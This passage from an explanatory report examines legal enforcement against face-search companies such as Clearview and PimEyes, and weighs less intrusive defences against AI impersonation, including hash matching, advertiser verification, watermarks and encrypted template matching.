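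Regulators do better against users in their own country. Sweden's regulator fined the national police more than $300,000 in 2021 for using Clearview unlawfully. This approach works for police forces and companies, but not for anonymous PimEyes customers. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview's executives, who may care more about prosecution than a fine on their company.

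The British case has run the longest and concerns whether the law applies to Clearview at all. In May 2022 the UK regulator, the ICO, fined the company £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year because Clearview worked for foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reversed that ruling and sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified.

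A foreign company that does not sell to people in Britain comes under British privacy law if its data processing relates to monitoring their behaviour. The Upper Tribunal read this test broadly, so software can count as monitoring behaviour when it collects, sorts and stores data for possible later use, even if no human watches. The law can also cover a company whose processing relates to monitoring done by someone else.

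Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it over three days from 19 October 2026 and does not appear to have ruled by early December. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the arguments as described by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the regulator. Clearview denies that it monitors anybody, and denies that its processing relates to monitoring by its clients. It also argues that services to foreign states are exempt. Privacy International replies that only states can claim such protection, and that the exemption would not matter if Clearview itself monitors people.

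The outcome also matters for defences against impersonation. PimEyes sells to the public, so it could not use the argument about foreign states for most of its searches, but it would benefit if the court narrowed the meaning of monitoring. For Loti, which is based in the United States, the answer may depend on whether it stores strangers' templates. Keeping them for later would look much like monitoring as the Upper Tribunal described it, but deleting them at once would not, at least for bystanders.

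### PimEyes and the Hamburg regulator

PimEyes has so far not been fined. In November 2025, the Hamburg data protection authority decided the 2020 complaint and found that PimEyes had acted unlawfully. It took no action beyond its information letter because PimEyes appeared to be based in Dubai and did not answer enquiries. During the case, PimEyes claimed to be based in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize. According to noyb, the authority apparently never checked whether those addresses were real.

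On 30 April 2026 noyb announced a lawsuit to make the authority act. noyb suggests freezing PimEyes' money in Europe, ordering the companies that host its service to delete data, or taking measures against its Georgian managing director personally. Those steps look more promising than another fine, because PimEyes needs payment and hosting companies to run a paid search engine, and some of them may have European offices. Winning the lawsuit would only oblige the authority to reconsider the complaint, so it would not immediately remove anybody's face from the index.

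The authority's caution is understandable, because regulators have limited staff and cases against companies that ignore them can fail. But its approach rewards companies for moving abroad and not replying. It also means European law is easiest to enforce against the design that does bystanders less harm. Google has large European offices and would have to respond to an order about YouTube's scan, while PimEyes could ignore one about its index.

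### Illinois and the rest of the United States

The United States has no general federal law on biometric privacy. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, so it could pursue a platform that promised to delete bystanders' templates but kept them. A platform that disclosed that it kept them would be harder to punish. Most of the relevant law therefore comes from the states.

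Illinois has the strictest state biometric privacy law. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to give written notice and obtain written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry or a voiceprint. People can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself, for $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. A platform that negligently scanned a million Illinois bystanders without their consent could owe $1 billion.

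*Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports that the class action can proceed after a federal appeals court refused to hear Apple's challenge.

However, YouTube has a useful precedent in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024). The federal appeals court for the western states considered a claim by a man who had no Facebook account but whose friends had posted photographs of him. Facebook computed a "face signature" from each face in a new photograph, compared it with its users' templates and did not store it. The court said the Illinois law can protect people who don't use a service, but it ruled for Facebook because the signatures could not identify the man.

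That is essentially YouTube's argument about bystanders, but the High Court in London decided the opposite about passers-by. The American court treated the template as harmless unless the company had something to match it to, whereas the High Court looked at the purpose of the whole system, which was to identify people. The American ruling applies in federal courts in California, where Google has its headquarters, but does not bind the Illinois state courts or the federal courts in Chicago.

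PimEyes and Clearview could not use the same defence, because they keep their indexes to identify people. Clearview's 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union permanently bars the company from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois law. It also required an opt-out for Illinois residents. The settlement had more effect than any of the European fines, probably because Clearview has its headquarters and much of its business in the United States.

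A separate class action has been less successful. According to the Seventh Circuit's *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), Clearview could not afford a large payment, so it offered the class the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company. The money would come from a public offering or sale of Clearview, or from a portion of its revenue. Each class member from Illinois would get ten shares of the money, each member from California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else in the class would get one.

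On 13 July 2026 the appeals court threw out the approval of this deal because nobody had represented the people who would get only one share. It saw no inherent problem with the stake or with the lack of an order to stop scraping. State attorneys general had objected to that omission, and according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) they wanted at least an opt-out for the whole class. A revised deal could therefore be lawful while leaving every face in the index and giving the people in it a financial interest in the company's success.

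The court was also sceptical of the claims from outside Illinois. It agreed that the claims under California, New York and Virginia law were "novel and untested", because none of the laws specifically targeted biometric data. It called the nationwide claim speculative, since Clearview had copied pictures that were already public.

Texas and Washington have biometric laws, but only each state's attorney general can enforce them. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over face recognition on Facebook photographs. Since January 2026, Texas law has also specified that a picture's presence on the internet is not in itself consent, unless the person in it made it public. That would help a bystander in a friend's holiday video more than a doctor who posts her own clips. Many other states require consent for biometric data in their general privacy laws, but they usually define such data as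 data used to identify a specific person, which leaves room for the argument that succeeded in the Facebook case.

### Laws that push towards searching

Other laws make a search more useful by helping people get fakes removed, though they don't require a search. The clearest example is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US federal law in May 2025. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove an intimate image, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know about, which they can do by comparing files rather than faces.

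A valid request must include information that helps the platform locate the image, so the 48-hour period starts only after the victim has found it, by chance or by searching.

The NO FAKES bill, as reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would go beyond intimate images by giving everyone a federal right over realistic AI replicas of their voice or appearance. After a complaint, a platform would have to remove the replica and use a digital fingerprint of the file to block new uploads of it. Like other copy detection, this would avoid scanning bystanders' faces but miss a new fake of the same person.

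Some governments have created or proposed rights over a person's likeness. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 2024, protects voices against AI imitation and lets victims sue. In 2025 the Danish government proposed changing copyright law so that people could demand the removal of realistic AI imitations of their face or voice, with exceptions for parody and satire. Both leave people to find the imitations themselves. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that members of the European Parliament reached a political agreement in March 2026 to add non-consensual sexual deepfakes to the AI Act's list of banned practices. The ban would restrict AI systems but would not require platforms to search for their output.

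| Law or proposal | What it covers | Must a platform look for fakes? |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Intimate images, real or AI-made | Only for identical copies, after a request |
| NO FAKES bill (US, 2025 text) | Realistic AI replicas of anybody's voice or appearance | Only for copies of a removed file |
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Imitations of a person's voice or likeness | No |
| Danish proposal (2025) | Realistic AI imitations of anybody | No, it responds to a demand |
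| Digital Services Act (EU) | Illegal content of every kind | No, it responds to notices |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent | Yes, for the most serious kinds, but not by face search |

Britain's Online Safety Act comes closest to requiring a search. It makes platforms take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering the most serious illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom, the regulator, has proposed that platforms compare uploads with fingerprints of known images, a method that finds only copies of those images.

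In the EU, the Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what users post. A national law that made YouTube check every upload for every citizen's face would almost certainly conflict with the Act. YouTube may still search voluntarily, subject to the GDPR.

The EU's highest court has nevertheless required some checks before publication. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), somebody had posted an advert on a Romanian site that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs. The court held that the operator of such a marketplace must identify adverts containing sensitive personal data before they appear, and check that the advertiser is the person shown or has that person's explicit consent. If courts extended this duty to video platforms, the platforms would be pushed towards checking who is uploading a sexual video rather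 than searching everybody's videos for one woman's face.

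## Would a less intrusive defence do the job?

Other defences could do much of what a broad face search does, and most of them never measure a bystander's face. They work well for paid adverts, reposted pictures and live calls, but badly when somebody posts a new fake of a private person on a public site, because often only the face or voice links the fake to its victim.

Judges use the proportionality test to decide whether an intrusion on someone's rights is justified. In the Bridges case about police cameras, the Court of Appeal quoted the British version, which has four steps. The measure must have an important enough aim, and it must help to achieve that aim. It must also be necessary, which it is not if a less intrusive measure would have worked "without unacceptably compromising the objective". Finally, its benefits must be in fair balance with the harm to people's rights. According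 to the UK Police Law Blog, Bridges conceded the first two steps, and the judges accepted that no less intrusive measure would have worked.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2019), which advises EU lawmakers on privacy, tells them to assess how well existing measures work before adding a new one. If the new measure is unnecessary, it tells them to drop or change it, whatever its benefits. This necessity test applies to public authorities, but a company that relies on legitimate interests under the GDPR must also show that it needs the data.

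Fighting AI impersonation is clearly a legitimate aim, and a search does find some fakes, so the dispute is mostly about necessity. An alternative does not have to catch every fake a search would. In the worked example of the doctor, the search left about four in five fake adverts online.

### Matching copies of known pictures

Hash matching finds copies of a picture that somebody has already reported. Software computes a short code, called a perceptual hash, from each picture, and similar pictures get similar codes. As *Double Down on Defense* (2026) explains, the software then compares a new picture's hash with those on a list and reports a match if one is close enough. The software still examines every upload, but the hash does not identify the people in the picture.

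StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL runs, uses this method for intimate images, including AI fakes. Victims compute the hash on their own device, without sending anyone the picture. By November 2025 the service's list held 2 million images, 97% more than a year earlier, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). The figure does not measure how many uploads platforms blocked.

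The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which fights child abuse images online, provides better evidence of results. IWF's *Image Intercept* reports that its tool for smaller companies checked 12.6 million files in 2025 and confirmed 16,339 matches with known abuse images, about one in 770. This shows that the method finds copies, but a count of matches can't show how many altered copies the tool missed.

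Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) confirmed in May that certain platforms in Britain should use hash matching against intimate images. In September, Ofcom (2026) gave platforms until the end of that month to adopt it or something equally effective. YouTube does not enrol children, but they can use Report Remove, a British service. In the first half of 2026 they sent it 420 reports of sexual images they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

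Hash matching fails when the victim doesn't have the picture. Zoe, quoted in STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, said this method does not help women whose rapists drugged them, and that many of them now think, "I need to start trawling the internet for pictures of me". A face search could look for those pictures for them.

Altered copies can also escape detection. Common perceptual hashes handle colour changes well but fail on cropped pictures, according to *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025). Platforms can accept looser matches, but Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) warns that this produces more false positives, so more people have to check the results.

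In the doctor's example, perfect blocking of reposts would raise the number of adverts removed for good from 192 to 274 per 1,000 with a face search, and from 43 to 61 with tip-offs alone. Hash matching makes any method of finding fakes more effective, but someone still has to find the first copy.

### Checking faces only in suspicious adverts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses face recognition as a second check. Its software first looks for signs of a scam in an advert's text, images and context (Meta, 2026). If a suspicious advert seems to use a public figure, the software compares the faces in it with that person's profile pictures. If a face matches and Meta judges the advert to be a scam, it blocks the advert. Meta promises to delete the face data it takes from the advert immediately, whether or not it finds a match (*Testing New Ways to Combat Scams*, 2024).

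Checking faces only in items that a first filter flags as likely fakes spares most bystanders from having their faces measured. Suppose a platform receives 100 million new items a day and the filter flags 1% of them. The platform never measures the faces in the other 99 million. With a false match rate of one in a million, an enrolled person would get about one false alert a day instead of 100. However, any fake the filter misses stays up. If the filter catches 70% of the fakes and the face check recognises 90% of those, the system finds 63%.

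Knowing whom the advert might be imitating also reduces false matches. At a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, checking an innocent person's face against all 500,000 public figures Meta protects would give a 39% chance of at least one false match, compared with one in a million if Meta checked it against a single suspected celebrity.

According to early results from Meta, relayed by Social Media Today, user reports of celebrity scam adverts had fallen by 22%, and face recognition had more than doubled the number of these adverts that Meta detected and removed in testing. Meta later told Fortune (2026) that it removed more than 159 million scam adverts of all kinds in 2025 and that user reports per advert view fell by over 55%. User reports are a weak measure, though, because people don't report an advert that has fooled them.

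Many scams still get through. Fortune cites a Reuters report that Meta showed users as many as 15 billion "high-risk" scam adverts a day. That figure counts views, so it can't be compared with the 159 million removals. The Next Web (2026) describes a deepfake of Martin Lewis promoting an investment scheme on Meta's platforms, and AI-altered images and voices of prominent Brazilian doctors used to sell fraudulent health products.

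On 3 December 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta was breaking EU law by not protecting users from scam adverts. It pointed to AI-made or altered content in which public figures seem to have made money from an investment, according to Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026). Meta can still reply, and the Commission has not set a fine.

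The check also leaves out most people, because Meta designed it for public figures. A family doctor like Sholas might not qualify, and sexual deepfakes and harassment may not look like scams. MediaPost's *Meta Must Do More To Protect Users From Deepfakes, Oversight Board Says* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, criticised the company's protection against harmful deepfakes, especially those used to harass refugees and women.

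Not everyone in Meta's gallery asked to join. In 2024 the company said it would notify public figures that it was enrolling them and let them opt out. YouTube's tool looks only for people who applied, but it scans far more bystanders.

### Controls on the tools that make fakes

AI companies could stop some impersonation before anyone posts it. A voice-cloning service can ask the customer to read a random sentence aloud, then compare that recording with the voice they want to clone. A video generator can ask for a short live selfie in the same way. Both are one-to-one checks that measure only the customer and the person in the sample. A generator can also refuse requests for sexual images of real people.

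The scammer can use a tool without these checks. The researchers who tested cloned Mandarin voices made them with three free systems, and anyone who runs such software on their own computer can ignore a company's rules. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) makes the same point about sexual deepfakes. DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program, uses a training image set about 28,000 times smaller than that of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Rules for the biggest AI companies therefore don't cover tools that need far less data.

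Sellers of such tools need customers, which gives governments and platforms another place to act. Britain has made it an offence to make or supply AI tools for creating intimate images. But *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that many adverts for tools that digitally undress people came from repeat offenders who were easy to detect. Better enforcement against those sellers would protect victims without scanning anyone's face.

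### Provenance records and watermarks

A provenance record is signed information attached to a file that shows which camera or program made it and how it was edited. C2PA is the main industry standard. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a signal that a generator hides in the picture or sound itself. Provenance records are easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't keep them, while watermarks often survive ordinary editing.

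Neither method shows whom a fake depicts, so neither can alert a victim. A fake from a free tool may have no mark, so an unmarked video could be real or fake. No company appears to have published how much impersonation its marks have prevented.

Marks would be more useful as a first filter, since a platform could limit its face search to videos that carry one. Provenance could also settle disputes. If a politician calls an embarrassing recording a deepfake, a signed record from the camera would be good evidence that it is real.

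Many tools for making sexual deepfakes already stamp their images "FAKE" or "AI-generated", as *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* points out, but these labels do not prevent harm to the victim.

### Checking who pays for the advert

A platform can require advertisers to prove who they are before it runs their adverts. Scammers who have to use their real identity risk prosecution, and a banned advertiser can't easily return under a new name. Only people who want to advertise have to go through this check, so it doesn't burden bystanders.

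It could work well because a few accounts can place thousands of adverts. The Next Web reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, linked 63 scam advertisers to more than 150,600 political adverts on Meta, or about 2,400 each. Together, the advertisers had spent $49 million.

Meta does not verify every advertiser. The Record reported in 2026 that verified advertisers supplied 70% of Meta's advertising revenue and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. When asked why it was not aiming for 100%, Meta said verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". A revenue target may miss the worst advertisers, because many small scam accounts could fit into the remaining 10%. *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the Commission also called for better advertiser verification in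 its preliminary findings.

In the doctor's example, advertiser checks would match the face search if they stopped only about a fifth of the fake adverts. They would also protect doctors who had never enrolled in anything. Criminals can get around the checks by hijacking a verified account or paying someone to open one.

Ordinary posts are harder to police, because nobody has to pay to publish them. The fake Sholas appeared on a TikTok account, which an advertiser check would not have covered. Verified badges help viewers recognise a doctor's real account, but only if they think to look. Requiring ID from everybody who posts would deter more impostors, but it would also expose whistleblowers and people like Dylan, the gay banker who posts under an alias. That could be more intrusive than a face scan whose data is deleted.

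### Calling back

Live calls need a defence that works during the call. A family can agree on a code word, which a parent can ask for if a caller sounds like their daughter in trouble. The parent can also hang up and ring the daughter's usual number. A company can require finance workers to confirm any unusual payment by calling a number already on file, whoever appears on the video call.

These rules collect no biometric data and work even against a perfect clone. They need preparation, and they fail when people panic or when the caller has a plausible excuse, such as a broken phone. They are also of little use in long romance scams, where the victim has only ever had the impostor's number. A web search would do no better in any of these cases. Nobody appears to have measured how much fraud the rules prevent.

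### Making the search itself less intrusive

In the final step of the EU's checklist, EDPS (2020) suggests adjusting measures that strike a poor balance by using less personal data, setting an expiry date or adding oversight. A search service could use several such safeguards.

PimEyes could require proof that users are searching for themselves, as YouTube and Loti do. It could compare a live selfie with the uploaded photograph and then delete the selfie, without storing any ID documents. This would stop a stalker from searching with a photograph of an ex-partner. It would not prevent theft of the index or stop the company from letting police use it.

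A service could search only for enrolled people and delete everybody else's template at once. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal said that a "crucial" element of the police system was how it handled data about people who did not match. Even so, the service would still have to measure everybody's face or voice before deleting the templates.

Each platform could also scan only its own uploads. The platform already has those videos, so no outside company would need to collect faces from the whole web. But each scan would cover less of the web, and coverage mattered more than matching accuracy in the doctor's example. If every big platform ran its own scan, the coverage could be similar, but a victim would have to enrol with each one and give it a template.

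Outside auditors could check promises that bystanders can't. They could inspect the code and storage, and confirm that engineers can't add a person's template unless that person has applied. They would have to return regularly, because the company could change the software the day after an audit. Audits would also make function creep easier to spot.

Companies could also publish their error rates. This would let a regulator judge whether the search works well enough to pass the necessity step, though it would not make the search less intrusive.

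### Matching encrypted templates

Encrypted matching lets a service compare templates without storing them in readable form. To compare two templates of 512 numbers each, the software multiplies each number in one by the corresponding number in the other and adds the results. Homomorphic encryption allows this calculation to be done on encrypted numbers and gives an encrypted answer, but multiplying encrypted numbers is slow.

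Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *IDFace*, avoided the multiplications. Their method has four steps:

1. For each enrolled person, the software finds the 341 numbers furthest from zero. It replaces each with 1 or −1, depending on its sign, and sets the other 171 to 0.
2. The first server encrypts these simplified templates and stores them. Only a second server has the key that decrypts them.
3. When a new face arrives, the first server simplifies its template in the same way. For every 1 it adds the encrypted numbers in that position, and for every −1 it subtracts them. This gives an encrypted score for each enrolled person.
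4. The second server decrypts the scores and reports the best match if it is above the threshold.

For example, suppose an enrolled template is (1, 0, −1, 1) and the new face gives (1, −1, −1, 0). The first server takes the template's first encrypted number and subtracts the second and third. The answer is 1 − 0 − (−1) = 2, but the server has only the encrypted result.

On a desktop processor, searching about a million encrypted templates took 0.13 to 0.75 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds without encryption. Kim and colleagues timed these searches with random numbers instead of real templates. The faster settings keep fewer numbers from the new face, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

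In a difficult test on real pictures, with a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%, the ordinary search found 96.4% of the people in the gallery, and the encrypted versions found 95.2% to 96.0%.

Simpler methods are much slower. In *CipherFace* (2025), the encrypted calculation for one pair of templates took about 29 milliseconds. At that speed, comparing one face with a million templates one at a time would take about eight hours.

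Cost is no longer a good reason to leave a gallery unencrypted. At the speeds in *IDFace*, a platform that checked 100 million faces a day against a million enrolled people would need about 150 desktop computers for the matching at the fastest setting and about 870 at the slowest. YouTube could easily afford either.

Encrypting the gallery would mainly protect enrolled people, because thieves who copied it without the key could not recover anyone's template. Bystanders gain almost nothing, because the first server handles the new face's template unencrypted. The second server receives every score, which reveals who matched. Kim and colleagues considered encrypting the new template unnecessary at airports and building entrances, the settings they had in mind.

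Some older methods can encrypt the new template as well, but they are slower. Encryption can't hide a face from a platform that holds a readable video of it, because the platform could compute the template again at any time. It also would not stop an operator that controls both servers from adding a template of someone who never enrolled.

### Where only a broad search would find the fake

Whether a less intrusive defence would be enough depends on the kind of impersonation and on how famous the victim is. The table assumes that platforms run the alternatives properly, but Meta's record on adverts shows they may not.

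| Kind of impersonation | Best less intrusive defence | Is a broad search the only way to find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid advert using a public figure | Advertiser verification and face checks on suspicious adverts | No |
| Paid advert using a private person | Advertiser verification | Only if the advertiser passes the check |
| Ordinary post selling a product with someone's face | Scam filter, then a face check | Often, if the filter misses it and the victim is little known |
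| Impostor account that reuses real clips | Copy detection and account checks | Rarely |
| Sexual picture that the victim already has | Hash matching | No |
| New sexual deepfake on a public site | Action against the tools that make it | Usually, if nobody tells the victim |
| Sexual deepfake in a closed group | Hash matching, if the victim gets a copy and the platform takes part | No, a web search can't reach it |
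| Political fake | Reports from the public and provenance records | Rarely for national figures, more often for local ones |
| Cloned voice over stock footage | Watermark detection, if the generator adds one | Often, but this needs a voice search, which makes more errors |
| Live call or private message | Call-back rules and code words | No, a web search can't reach it |
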